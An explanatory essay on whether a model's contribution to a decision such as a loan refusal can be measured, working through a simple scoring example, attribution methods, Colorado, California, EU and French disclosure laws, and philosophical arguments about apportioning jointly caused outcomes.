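# Can a model's contribution to a decision be measured?

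## How a model enters a decision

Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies often decide about people with the help of a model, which is a formula or computer program that takes in facts about a person and produces a number or a verdict. The facts, such as income or years in the last job, are the model's inputs, which much of the technical literature calls features. The number or verdict is the output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists the usual forms of output as predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores. It is one of several laws that require an organisation to explain a model's role in a decision that goes against someone. The decision is the final act that reaches the person, and it may combine the output with fixed rules and somebody's judgement.

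A person who gets a refusal can reasonably ask how much the model had to do with it. Whether a number can answer that question depends on which of two things "had to do with it" means.

### One refusal from start to finish

Take a lender with a very simple model:

score = 2 × income in thousands + 3 × years of credit history

The lender's cut-off for approval is 110 points. An applicant has an income of 40 and 4 years of credit history. Income adds 80 points and history adds 12, for a score of 92, which is 18 short. A loan officer sees the score and the applicant's file, which holds the application form, some bank statements and a letter from an employer. The officer has the authority to depart from the cut-off, but refuses the loan.

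The model produced only the score of 92. The lender's cut-off, which is not part of the formula, turned that score into a suggestion to refuse. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 90, the same score would suggest approval. A person then considered the case using information that the formula did not include, and may not have written down their reasons.

Commercial lending at large banks has long combined a scorecard with a manager's judgement. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard gave points for each of a borrower's characteristics, and the total set a preliminary risk rating from 1 (low) to 15 (high). A manager then considered that rating and whatever else the bank knew, including impressions of the borrower's leadership, and set the final rating that the bank used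 in its lending decision. Managers changed the rating often, more often towards higher risk than lower, and some changes were large, with a few borrowers going from 7 to 13. Managers could also bring their judgement into the scorecard's inputs by altering balance-sheet figures beforehand, for example by substituting the bank's own valuation of a property.

A more recent case involves a far bigger model but the same order of events. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI system draws on more than 20,000 variables and writes a report that recommends approval or denial and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, holds an online meeting of about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and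 decides. The AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved. Its reports may still have influenced those loans, because an officer who rejects a recommended denial can still use the proposed rate.

Lenders also differ in when a person gets involved. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, in which the US consumer finance regulator explains its rules on refusal notices, distinguishes several routes. An application can fail on its score alone, or pass on score and then fail when someone assesses the record. If the score lands in a "gray band", a person's assessment decides the matter. Some lenders also refuse automatically on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, whatever the score. The applicant's 92 would lead to refusal at a lender that turns down everyone below 110, but to review by an officer at a lender whose gray band runs from 80 to 110.

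A model can influence a decision without recommending anything. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which an algorithm reads a whole job application and picks out a few facts for the hiring manager, who sees only those facts before making the decision.

### Two questions under one word

In the case of the 92, "contribution" may mean how much each input accounts for the score (input contribution) or how much the score accounts for the refusal (model contribution). Input contribution depends on the formula, but model contribution can't be read off the formula because it depends on the lender's rules and the officer's thinking.

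Knowing exactly how much each input contributed to a score does not establish how much the score contributed to the decision. Suppose the lender simplified its model so that the score depended only on income. Suppose also that the officer saw the score, gave it no weight, and refused the loan because the employer's letter looked forged. The model contributed nothing to this refusal. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that income made up 100% of the score, but the applicant would almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the loan was refused because of income.

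The opposite gap occurs in practice. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A German court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient, which is fairly strong evidence on model contribution. The woman got very little evidence on input contribution. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the elements that went into the calculation or their weights. It added that its partners, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The CJEU noted that lenders generally don't have information about how a score is produced, so the woman needed SCHUFA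 to explain the score and the lender to explain the decision.

It is tempting to chain the two answers together. If income accounts for most of the score, and the score for most of the decision, then surely income accounts for most of the decision. This inference fails even where no human is involved, and Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a small constructed example. A system has three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). It computes

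score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

and acts whenever the score is at least 1. In the case at hand all three inputs are present and the score is 22. A widely used method for dividing up a score, the Shapley value, credits C with 10 of those points and A and B with 6 each, which makes C the largest contributor to the output. Yet C cannot affect the decision. If A or B is present, the score has already reached 1 without C; if both are absent, C adds nothing. The cut-off breaks the chain, because all that survives of the score is which side of the line it fell on.

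### What would have changed, and compared with whom

Much of the argument about contribution concerns counterfactual effects, the differences between what happened and what would have happened with one factor changed or absent. In the running example, an income of 49 instead of 40 would raise the score to exactly 110 and change the suggestion to approval. Ten years of history instead of four would do the same. An income of 45 would raise the score by 10 points, to 102, which is an effect on the output but not on the suggestion.

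Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that such effects are easy to observe in a computer system, because someone can change an input, run the system again and look at the result. This shows how the system behaves, but not that a higher income would make this applicant a better payer. To measure the model's contribution, we would need to know what the officer would have done with the same file and no score, or with the same file and a score of 115, and those two questions could well have different answers. Nobody can rerun the officer's decision to find out, because the officer has already read the score of 92.

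An attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input, that someone presents as the input contributions in a single case. Lending software often shows these numbers as a chart. In the experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), some explanations gave each input of a loan request its own bar. The bar's sign showed whether the input counted for or against the AI's prediction, and its length showed by how much.

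Every such number depends on a comparison. Saying that an income of 40 lowered the score assumes some other income, which comes from a reference case or population called the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has an income of 50 and 10 years of history, and so scores 130. The applicant scores 38 points lower, and the attribution is −20 for income (10 thousand less, at 2 points per thousand) and −18 for history (6 years less, at 3 points per year). If the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no credit history, the arithmetic is equally correct, but the attribution becomes +80 for income and +12 for history.

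The applicant cannot tell from either pair of numbers what would have led to approval. The −20 and −18 explain a gap of 38 points from the reference applicant, but the gap to the cut-off was 18, and the attribution does not show that closing either part alone would have been enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same complaint about a credit denial in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. The applicant cannot tell from the weights whether changing income or loan amount alone would have secured the loan, whether both had to change, or whether even changing both would not have been enough.

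### One case and the run of cases

The finding that banks refuse low scorers in almost all cases makes it likely that the score was decisive for any given low scorer. The woman in the SCHUFA case could still have been an exception, because a lender with some other objection to her would have refused her whatever her score.

The 61% from the Chinese lender is also an average, and it covers only approved loans. If officers approved 100 loans, 61 of them against the AI's advice, the AI might have recommended denying 100 applications or 1,000. In the second case, officers followed the great majority of its recommendations to deny. The figure shows that officers approved many loans despite such recommendations, but it does not give the rate at which they overrode them, let alone how much weight any one recommendation carried.

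An average can also stay the same while the individual cases change. In an interview for *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University described a field experiment with loan evaluators who worked from an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Lu varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind each recommendation. Seeing them did not substantially raise the rate of disagreement, but evaluators became better at overriding the algorithm when it was wrong. Measuring the model's influence only by how often evaluators agreed with it would have shown almost no difference between the two conditions, even though seeing the signals changed whether some applicants got a loan.

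Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a model influenced a single decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a system that flags uncertain credit predictions to a human lender, and in two of its scenarios the lender denies credit. In one, the model predicts high risk and the lender agrees. In the other, the model predicts low risk and the lender overrides it. The second denial plainly did not come from following the model, but the first is harder to interpret because the lender may have deferred to the prediction or reached the same view alone.

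The running example has this ambiguity. The score pointed to refusal, and the officer refused. The officer may have looked only at the 92, or the bank statements may have been so bad that a score of 130 would not have helped. The lender's records would look the same either way, and knowing that its officers follow the score 95% of the time would not settle which happened in this case.

### Four kinds of answer

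An answer to "How much did it contribute?" can be a yes or no, a ranking, the size of an effect, or a share. Each kind of answer can be about the inputs or about the model.

| Kind of answer | Input contribution | Model contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Would a different income have given a different score? | Would the officer have decided differently without the score? |
| Ranking | Which pulled the score down more, income or history? | Which mattered more to the officer, the score or the file? |
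| Size of effect | How many points would an income of 49 have added? | How much likelier was approval with a score of 115? |
| Share | What percentage of the shortfall comes from income? | What percentage of the refusal comes from the score? |

This lender's formula is short and known, so the input questions all have answers. A different income would have changed the score, and an income of 49 would have added 18 points. Those answers don't depend on the baseline, but the ranking of the inputs and income's share of the shortfall do. Against a reference applicant with an income of 50 and 10 years of history, income lowered the score by 20 points and history by 18, so income ranks first and its share is 20 out of 38, or about 53%. Against a reference applicant with an income of 45 and the same 10 years, income lowered the score by only 10 points, so history ranks first and income's share drops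 to 10 out of 28, or about 36%.

The model contribution column is still blank. The formula doesn't help fill it in, and one refusal by one officer provides very little evidence. A yes or no looks like the easiest answer to get, and Colorado's statute depends on a yes or no answer to whether an output "materially influenced" a decision. Many people would expect a percentage, but it is not obvious that "60% of the refusal" describes anything. Later sections examine which of the four answers anyone can give for real models with thousands of inputs, and for decisions that a person also helped make.

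## What laws require organisations to say about a model's role

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, would have required organisations to state how much a model contributed to a decision. It covered lenders, employers, landlords and others who turned someone down with the help of a high-risk AI system. They would have had to give that person the main reasons for the decision, including "the degree to which, and manner in which" the system contributed to it. A "degree" sounds like a size or a share, but the act gave no unit. A lender might have written "60%" or "to a considerable extent". The Colorado General Assembly replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody learned which of these a regulator would accept.

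Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The statute calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer and the company that makes it a developer. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to send a plain-language description of the decision and of "the role" the system played in it. The replacement drops the word "degree". A notice could therefore describe the system's role as "Our officer considered an automated score along with your file", without indicating how much the score mattered.

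The statute requires organisations to disclose even less about the inputs. On request, the person can learn the types, categories and sources of personal data that the system used, but not how much each contributed to the output. If the person asks for a human to reconsider the decision, the reviewer must have access to the "principal factors used to generate the output", which are in effect the inputs that contributed most. The statute doesn't require anyone to share these factors with the person.

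### Colorado's threshold: material influence

These duties apply only if the system's output "materially influenced" the decision, so every deployer has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's contribution before it writes to anyone. Under the statute, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter legally, and it must also affect the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

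The statute supports two readings of the second condition. The phrase "affects the outcome" seems to require that the outcome would otherwise have been different, but the statute's list of ways to affect an outcome includes scoring, ranking, recommending and "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". In the running example, the loan officer read the score of 92, gave it no weight and refused the loan because the employer's letter looked forged. If the score had to change the outcome, it had no material influence, but if it is enough that the system scored the applicant and the officer's procedure included reading the score, it arguably did.

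The legislature allowed the attorney general to settle such points with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". On 11 August 2026 the attorney general's office put forward two alternative standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and invited comments on which to adopt. They differ mainly in what makes a factor de minimis:

- Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it had "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Other factors may have mattered more without making it so.
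- Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not "a substantial factor". It may fail that test because other factors, independent of the output, "played a significantly larger role".

Suppose the officer later explains that the refusal was mostly due to three missed rent payments shown on the bank statements, and that the low score made refusing feel safer. The score counts under Standard 1, since its impact was small but more than trifling, but it may well not count under Standard 2. For Standard 1, the deployer needs a rough estimate of the score's effect to compare with a very low threshold. Under Standard 2, the deployer has to rank the score against everything else that influenced the decision, with some sense of how far the top factor outweighs the second.

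It's hard to see how anyone would establish that distance. The department listed five considerations for Standard 2. One is whether the output played a significantly smaller role than the other information, which repeats the definition. Another is whether the other information pointed to the same outcome. The remaining three are whether the decision-maker analysed other information, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide differently. A deployer can document all three, and they are evidence that the officer was in a position to think independently, but an officer in that position can still accept an output of 92 without further thought.

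### The presumption, and the argument about it

Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding (or used it to choose which data to look at), and it was consistent with the outcome. The refusal in the running example meets all three conditions, so the lender would have to produce evidence that the score was de minimis.

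The relevant evidence differed between the two standards. Among the examples under Standard 1 was a record showing that the decision-maker had reached an independent judgment before the output became available. Such a record is about the best evidence possible in a single case, because it comes close to showing what the officer would have done without the score. Another example was a documented and consistently applied rule that decided the outcome, such as a minimum grade average. A lender that refuses every applicant with a recent bankruptcy could rely on such a rule. Under Standard 2, the relevant evidence was instead that the decision-maker had reviewed substantial other information, that this information was consistent with the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the necessary authority and understanding. An officer could meet all these conditions and still have been swayed by the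 score.

In an interim draft of 6 October 2026, the department chose Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses, welcomed the choice of standard but objected to the presumption. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) said that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". He argued that it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

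This is logically correct, because a reviewer can often agree with a tool without being influenced by it. If a tool and a reviewer each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, make unrelated mistakes, and never see each other's work, both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. If both were more accurate, they would agree even more often. If the reviewer then starts reading the tool's output but still ignores it, the presumption applies to all of those agreements.

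A presumption can be rebutted, though, and one side has to bear the burden of proof. The deployer knows what its officer read and in what order, but the applicant doesn't, so applicants who had to prove influence would nearly always lose, whatever had really happened. The Chamber's proposed replacement doesn't measure causation either. Crenshaw recommended dropping the agreement condition and relying on the decision-maker's authority, understanding, independent review and ability to reject the result, which show only that influence was avoidable. A better answer to the Chamber's objection would be to reward deployers for recording a judgment before the score appears. The interim draft may allow this, since Crenshaw says it accepts consistently applied cut-offs, independent review and "other contemporaneous evidence" as grounds for rebuttal.

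The Chamber has a stronger case for another request, that the department exclude tools that only apply criteria people have set in advance. In one of the August draft's examples, an organisation denies help with closing costs because a system found that the applicant's income was above the programme's $75,000 limit. A clerk with the same form and limit would reach the same result without the software, so it would be odd to attribute the denial to a model rather than to the limit.

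The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, by contrast, called the draft a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility, as EPIC reported after the public hearing on 26 October. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 gives some support to that concern. A landlord could have a knowledgeable employee review the tenant-screening score before the decision, give that employee a file to read and the power to disagree, and then argue that the score was de minimis. The landlord's paperwork would look the same even if the employee went along with nearly every score.

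The rules were still proposals at the October hearing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups there asked the attorney general to revisit them because of possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. By early December the attorney general had apparently not adopted a final version. The statute requires rules on notices and consumers' rights by 1 January 2027, but it makes rules on material influence optional. If the department dropped the rules on material influence or didn't finish them in time, deployers would have only the statute's two conditions to go by.

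### What a Colorado notice would tell the reader

The August draft would require more in a notice than the statute does. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a notice would have to describe the roles of the system, any human reviewers and any other systems. It would also have to give the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome in specific terms, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards or policies". If a score was among the reasons, the person would learn the score itself, for example a property-damage risk of 82 out of 100.

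Several of the department's sample notices describe the system as "the sole basis" of a decision, such as the size of a tenant's deposit. Others say that a system was used and that an employee reviewed the result. The sample that comes nearest to giving a number tells an unsuccessful job applicant that an automated score was "equally weighted" with the interviewers' scores.

The notice doesn't establish that the model was half the reason for the rejection, though most readers would take it that way. Equal weighting describes the formula that combined the scores, but how far each score moved the result also depends on how much the scores varied. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100 and the employer averages them. In this batch of applicants, the automated scores range from 70 to 74 and the interview scores from 30 to 95. The automated score can then change the gap between two applicants'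 averages by at most 2 points, while the interview score can change it by up to 32.5. The interviews almost entirely determined who ranked higher. If the spreads were reversed, the model would have done so, and the employer could truthfully send the same notice.

The samples also fail to separate the reasons for a system's recommendation from the reasons for the final decision. In one, an employer uses a system to recommend promotions, and two people review its recommendations. The notice to an employee who was denied promotion gives her performance evaluations and her score on a technical assessment as the principal reasons. The system based its recommendation on these inputs, but they are the reasons for the decision only if each reviewer either accepted the recommendation or weighed the same things in the same way. The example doesn't indicate that they did, and if a reviewer turned her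 down for some other reason, the notice would be wrong.

The draft would also require explanations to be accurate. A deployer would not comply if it were "not able to explain" how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the influence. For the inputs, this rule is demanding but clear, and it would stop organisations from using a system's complexity as an excuse for not understanding it. The rule is harder to apply to the model's contribution, because a lender that cannot rebut the presumption must treat the score as influential and then accurately explain an influence that neither it nor its officer may be able to detect.

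The applicant with the score of 92 might never see any of this. Under the August draft, a creditor that sends the refusal notice required by federal credit law need only add details of the system and the applicant's rights, and can leave out the separate description of the system's role. Under the statute, the notice may include a brief statement that a covered system materially influenced the decision. A tenant or job applicant in Colorado would therefore learn more about a model's role than a borrower would, although credit scoring is the oldest and most thoroughly documented use of models in the field.

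The draft mentions percentages once in connection with these notices, where it allows a deployer to tell people the five most common outputs of its system and the percentage of consumers who received each in the previous year. This would help a person see how unusual a score of 92 is, but not how much that score contributed to the decision.

### Shares of fault

SB 26-189 requires apportionment in only one place, section 6-1-1707. When a person sues for unlawful discrimination under Colorado's existing laws over a decision that a system materially influenced, the court must allocate fault among deployers and developers "based on their relative fault for the violation". Courts commonly apportion fault in percentages in other kinds of case, so a Colorado judgment may one day assign 70% of the fault to an employer and 30% to the company that sold it a hiring tool.

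The developer's share of the fault does not measure the model's contribution to the decision, because the statute limits when a developer is liable. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and only to the extent that the system materially influenced the decision. Suppose an employer takes a tool made for ranking warehouse applicants, uses it to choose managers against the developer's instructions, and rejects everyone the tool ranks low. The model's output determined every rejection, but the developer's share of the fault is zero because the employer misused the tool. Fault depends on what each company did and should have done, and a court can assess that without knowing how much the score influenced anyone's decision.

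The companies cannot simply settle the matter by contract, because the statute voids clauses that would make one company cover the other's liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions, with an exception for developers whose systems were used in unintended ways. The statute provides no method for determining each company's share.

### California's test: was a human involved?

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's statute. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compares the two. California's rules cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it,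 review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review.

This is a yes-or-no test of how the business organises its decisions. The lender falls outside these rules if an officer understands the score, studies the file and may depart from the cut-off, even if the 92 was the officer's entire reason for refusing. A business can apply the test before making any decisions, but the test treats the officer's opportunity to disagree as if it were disagreement. Colorado's Standard 2 uses much the same criteria, so the interim draft moved Colorado some way towards California. In Colorado, however, the criteria bear on whether a factor was substantial and do not by themselves take a system outside the law's scope.

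A business that California's rules cover must tell people, before it uses the system, which categories of personal information affect the output, what type of output the system produces, whether the output is the sole factor in the decision, and what part any human plays. The sole-factor question is again a yes or no. If the answer is no, the business must describe the human's role but need not estimate the relative weight of the factors. The rules don't apply when a human's role is substantial enough to pass the three-part test, so the humans described in these notices will mostly be people who lacked the knowledge, information or authority to decide for themselves. Afterwards, a person who asks can get the output in their case, the parameters that produced it and an account of how the business used it.

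### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, appears to set an even stricter threshold. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A business could read "solely" to mean that it owes no explanation if it puts a person at the end of the process.

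SCHUFA made a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), saying that it only calculated scores and that the lenders decided. Had the CJEU agreed, the woman who brought the case could not have got an explanation, because the lender that owed her one didn't have the information, and SCHUFA, which did, owed her nothing. The court avoided this by treating the calculation of the score as itself an automated decision wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it.

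The "draws strongly" test sets a threshold for a model's contribution somewhere above the middle, but provides no scale for measuring it. The court had an easy case because the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judgment gives no way to decide harder cases, such as whether the Chinese lender's officers draw strongly on AI reports that they sometimes overrule but may still use to set a rate. The court also didn't explain how a finding about lenders' general practice applies to a single refusal.

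The court treated the score itself as the decision, which also simplified what has to be explained. An explanation of the score's inputs then counts as an explanation of the decision, without covering the officer or the cut-off. This helps people like the woman who was refused a loan. But it is a legal construction, and the earlier example with inputs A, B and C showed that the largest contributor to a score can be irrelevant to what the score triggers.

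In 2025 the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The court said it could be enough, for example, to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

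That comes closer than any other legal demand in this section to something a lender can calculate exactly. The lender would tell the applicant who scored 92 that an income of 49 instead of 40, or ten years of credit history instead of four, would have brought the score to 110. These counterfactual effects need no baseline, and anyone with access to the formula can check them. The court offered them as one acceptable form of explanation but did not require them. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

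The EU's AI Act creates a right similar to Colorado's. Under Article 86, a person adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits, can ask the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". Because the first explanation is about procedure, a lender can give it by saying who saw the score, at what stage and with what authority to depart from it, without knowing which factor decided a particular case. The main elements of the decision are closer to principal reasons, a short ranking whose length and order the Act does not specify.

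Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is unclear whether the postponement covers it. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so people may find it difficult to use before the rest of the high-risk regime applies.

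Since 2017, France's code on relations between the public and the administration has entitled people to ask a public body about an individual decision that it based on an algorithm. The body must tell them the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution to the decision, as well as the parameters and, where applicable, the weights it applied to their situation. The duty covers only public bodies and has exceptions for secrets protected by law. It is the closest to the requirement Colorado gave up and, like that requirement, provides no unit for the degree. A reader given a list of weights, like the "equally weighted" scores in Colorado's sample notice, still has to work out how much each item moved the result.

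None of these laws, whether in force now or from January 2027, requires a percentage for input contribution or model contribution. US federal law also doesn't require one in the notices lenders send after refusing credit, which must state the principal reasons. The table sorts the requirements by the kind of answer that would satisfy them. It lists laws that require only a description of the model's role under "yes or no", because such a description must at least confirm that the output played a part.

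| Law | Operative wording | Which contribution | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (never took effect) | "the degree to which, and manner in which" the system contributed | Model | Size of effect or share |
| Colorado SB 26-189, threshold | "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Model | Yes or no |
| Colorado SB 26-189, notice | "the role" the system played | Model | Yes or no, with a description |
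| Colorado SB 26-189, lawsuits | "relative fault" | Neither; it divides blame between companies | Share |
| Colorado draft rules, Standard 2 | other factors "played a significantly larger role" | Model | Ranking |
| Colorado draft rules, notice | "principal reason(s)" | Input, presented as reasons for the decision | Ranking, top places only |
| California regulations, threshold | "substantially replace" | Model | Yes or no |
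| California regulations, notice | sole factor, or one among others | Model | Yes or no |
| French administrative code | degree and manner of contribution; weights where applicable | Both | Size of effect or share, with no unit |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | "solely"; "draws strongly" | Model | Yes or no |
| GDPR Article 15, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Input | Size of effect is one acceptable form |
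| AI Act Article 86 | "the role of the AI system"; "the main elements of the decision" | Both | Yes or no with a description; ranking |

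## Whether a jointly caused outcome has shares

French law asks for the degree of an algorithm's contribution, and Colorado's abandoned act did too, but neither gave a unit. Perhaps the drafters expected somebody else to choose one. There is a less comfortable possibility, which biologists and philosophers have discussed for decades: when several things bring about an outcome together, there may be no such quantity as each one's share. For a refusal that came from a model and a person, the sceptical argument goes like this:

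1. Causes have shares of an outcome only if their separate effects add up to the whole.
2. When causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, their separate effects don't add up.
3. The causes of a decision usually interact.
4. So a decision usually has no shares for anyone to measure.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone who wants to report "60% of the refusal" therefore has to reject one of them.

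### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one only mixes mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, because neither material would make a wall alone. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

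Some causes in physics make separate contributions, as in bricklaying. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and notes that this is a proper question in classical physics. A physicist can work out the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then add them. Neither force depends on whether the other is present.

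The lender's formula is additive in the same way. Having 10 thousand less income lowers the score by 20 points whether the applicant has four years of credit history or ten. That is why the 38-point gap from the reference applicant divided exactly into 20 and 18.

Suppose the lender multiplied instead:

score = income in thousands × years of credit history

The reference applicant, with an income of 50 thousand and a 10-year history, now scores 500. The applicant, with 40 thousand and 4 years, scores 160, which is 340 lower. Lowering only the reference applicant's income reduces the score by 100, and shortening only their history reduces it by 300. Those effects total 400, which is 60 more than the gap. Raising only the applicant's income adds 40, and lengthening only their history adds 240. Those total 280, which is 60 less than the gap. The 60 is the 10 thousand difference in income multiplied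 by the 6-year difference in history, so it can't be attributed to either input alone. Income's share of the gap is 29% if we lower income first and 12% if we lower it last. The Shapley value, which the next section explains, splits the 60 equally and gives income 21%.

Whether causes interact can depend on the scale used to report the result, a complication the wall example doesn't show. The lender could report the logarithm of this score, take the logarithm of the cut-off too, and approve exactly the same people. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the inputs' effects would then add up perfectly, with income accounting for about 20% of the gap. Premise 2 still holds, but an input's share of the score depends on which scale the lender uses, even though the applicant is refused on either one.

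### Why decisions usually interact

Even when a score is additive, a suggestion based on a cut-off is not. Under the lender's original formula, the reference applicant scores 130 and the cut-off is 110. An applicant with the lower income but ten years of history scores 110 and passes. One with the higher income but only four years of history scores 112 and also passes. The actual applicant has both shortfalls, scores 92 and fails. Income accounts for 53% of the lost points and history for 47%, but the suggestion to refuse would not have been made without both shortfalls.

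An officer adds another layer of interaction, and the form it takes depends on the lender's procedure.

A lender automatically approves every applicant its model scores at 110 or higher and sends the rest to an officer, who may still approve them. The model gives one applicant a 92, and the officer refuses the loan. Either a passing score or the officer's approval would have prevented the refusal. The model and the officer therefore each have a counterfactual effect of 100% of the refusal, and the two effects total 200%.

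Suppose a lender approves only applicants who score above a cut-off and also satisfy a loan officer, and one applicant fails both tests. The officer would have refused the loan even if the score had been better, and the score would have ruled it out even if the officer had been more sympathetic. Because either failure was enough for a refusal, removing just one changes nothing. The effects therefore total 0%, although something obviously caused the refusal.

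**The officer decides first.** The officer reads the file, thinks the employer's letter looks forged, and sends the refusal before opening the score. Had the officer found nothing wrong, the lender would have opened the score, seen 92 and refused anyway. The effects again total 0%. Most people would still say that the officer's judgment caused this refusal and that the score did nothing, since nobody had looked at it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without one factor gives the same result here as in the case where either factor suffices, but a record of when the officer decided can distinguish the two.

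The argument doesn't apply to some decisions, particularly those that set an amount. Suppose a model adds 2 percentage points to a borrower's interest rate, and the loan officer adds 1 more because the borrower's business depends on a single customer. If each would have added the same amount without the other, the model accounts for two-thirds of the increase. But if the officer added only 1 point because the model had already added 2, the model has no definite share. Premise 3 still looks right for yes-or-no decisions.

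### Why averaging over many cases doesn't supply the share

A lender could ask how much of the variation among all its decisions is associated with the score, instead of how much the score contributed to a single refusal. Lewontin's paper is mainly about this change of question. Geneticists could not say how many inches of one man's height came from his genes, so they asked how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with variation in genes. The usual tool is the analysis of variance, which divides the total variation among the causes and their interaction.

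The lender refuses an applicant only if the score is low and the officer says no. Half of its applicants score low, and its officers would say no to 90% of applicants regardless of score. The score then accounts for about 82% of the variance in outcomes, the officers for 9%, and the interaction for 9%. If the officers would instead say no to only 10%, the score's part would drop to 5%, and the officers and the interaction would account for 47% each. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, and so is the position of the applicant with a 92 and a no from the officer.

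Lewontin called such an analysis "local" because its results depend on who happens to be in the population. He also warned against using it to predict what would happen if one source of variation disappeared. The generous officers leave 5% of applicants without a loan. If the lender made these officers always say no, they would no longer be a source of variation, but the share of applicants without a loan would rise to 50% and the variance would be about five times as large.

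*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that when two causes are entangled, it makes no sense to give either one particular credit in a single case. One factor may still account for more of the variation in a population, but the paper argues that the analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring even that. A lender could truthfully publish the 82% as a description of last year's decisions, as long as it did not apply the figure to an individual refusal.

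### Counting the changes needed

Computer scientists have a number for single cases that doesn't require effects to add up. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, which first appeared in 2004, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

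Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, one voter's switch would change the result only if five others had switched first, making it 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, each of the six winning voters was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

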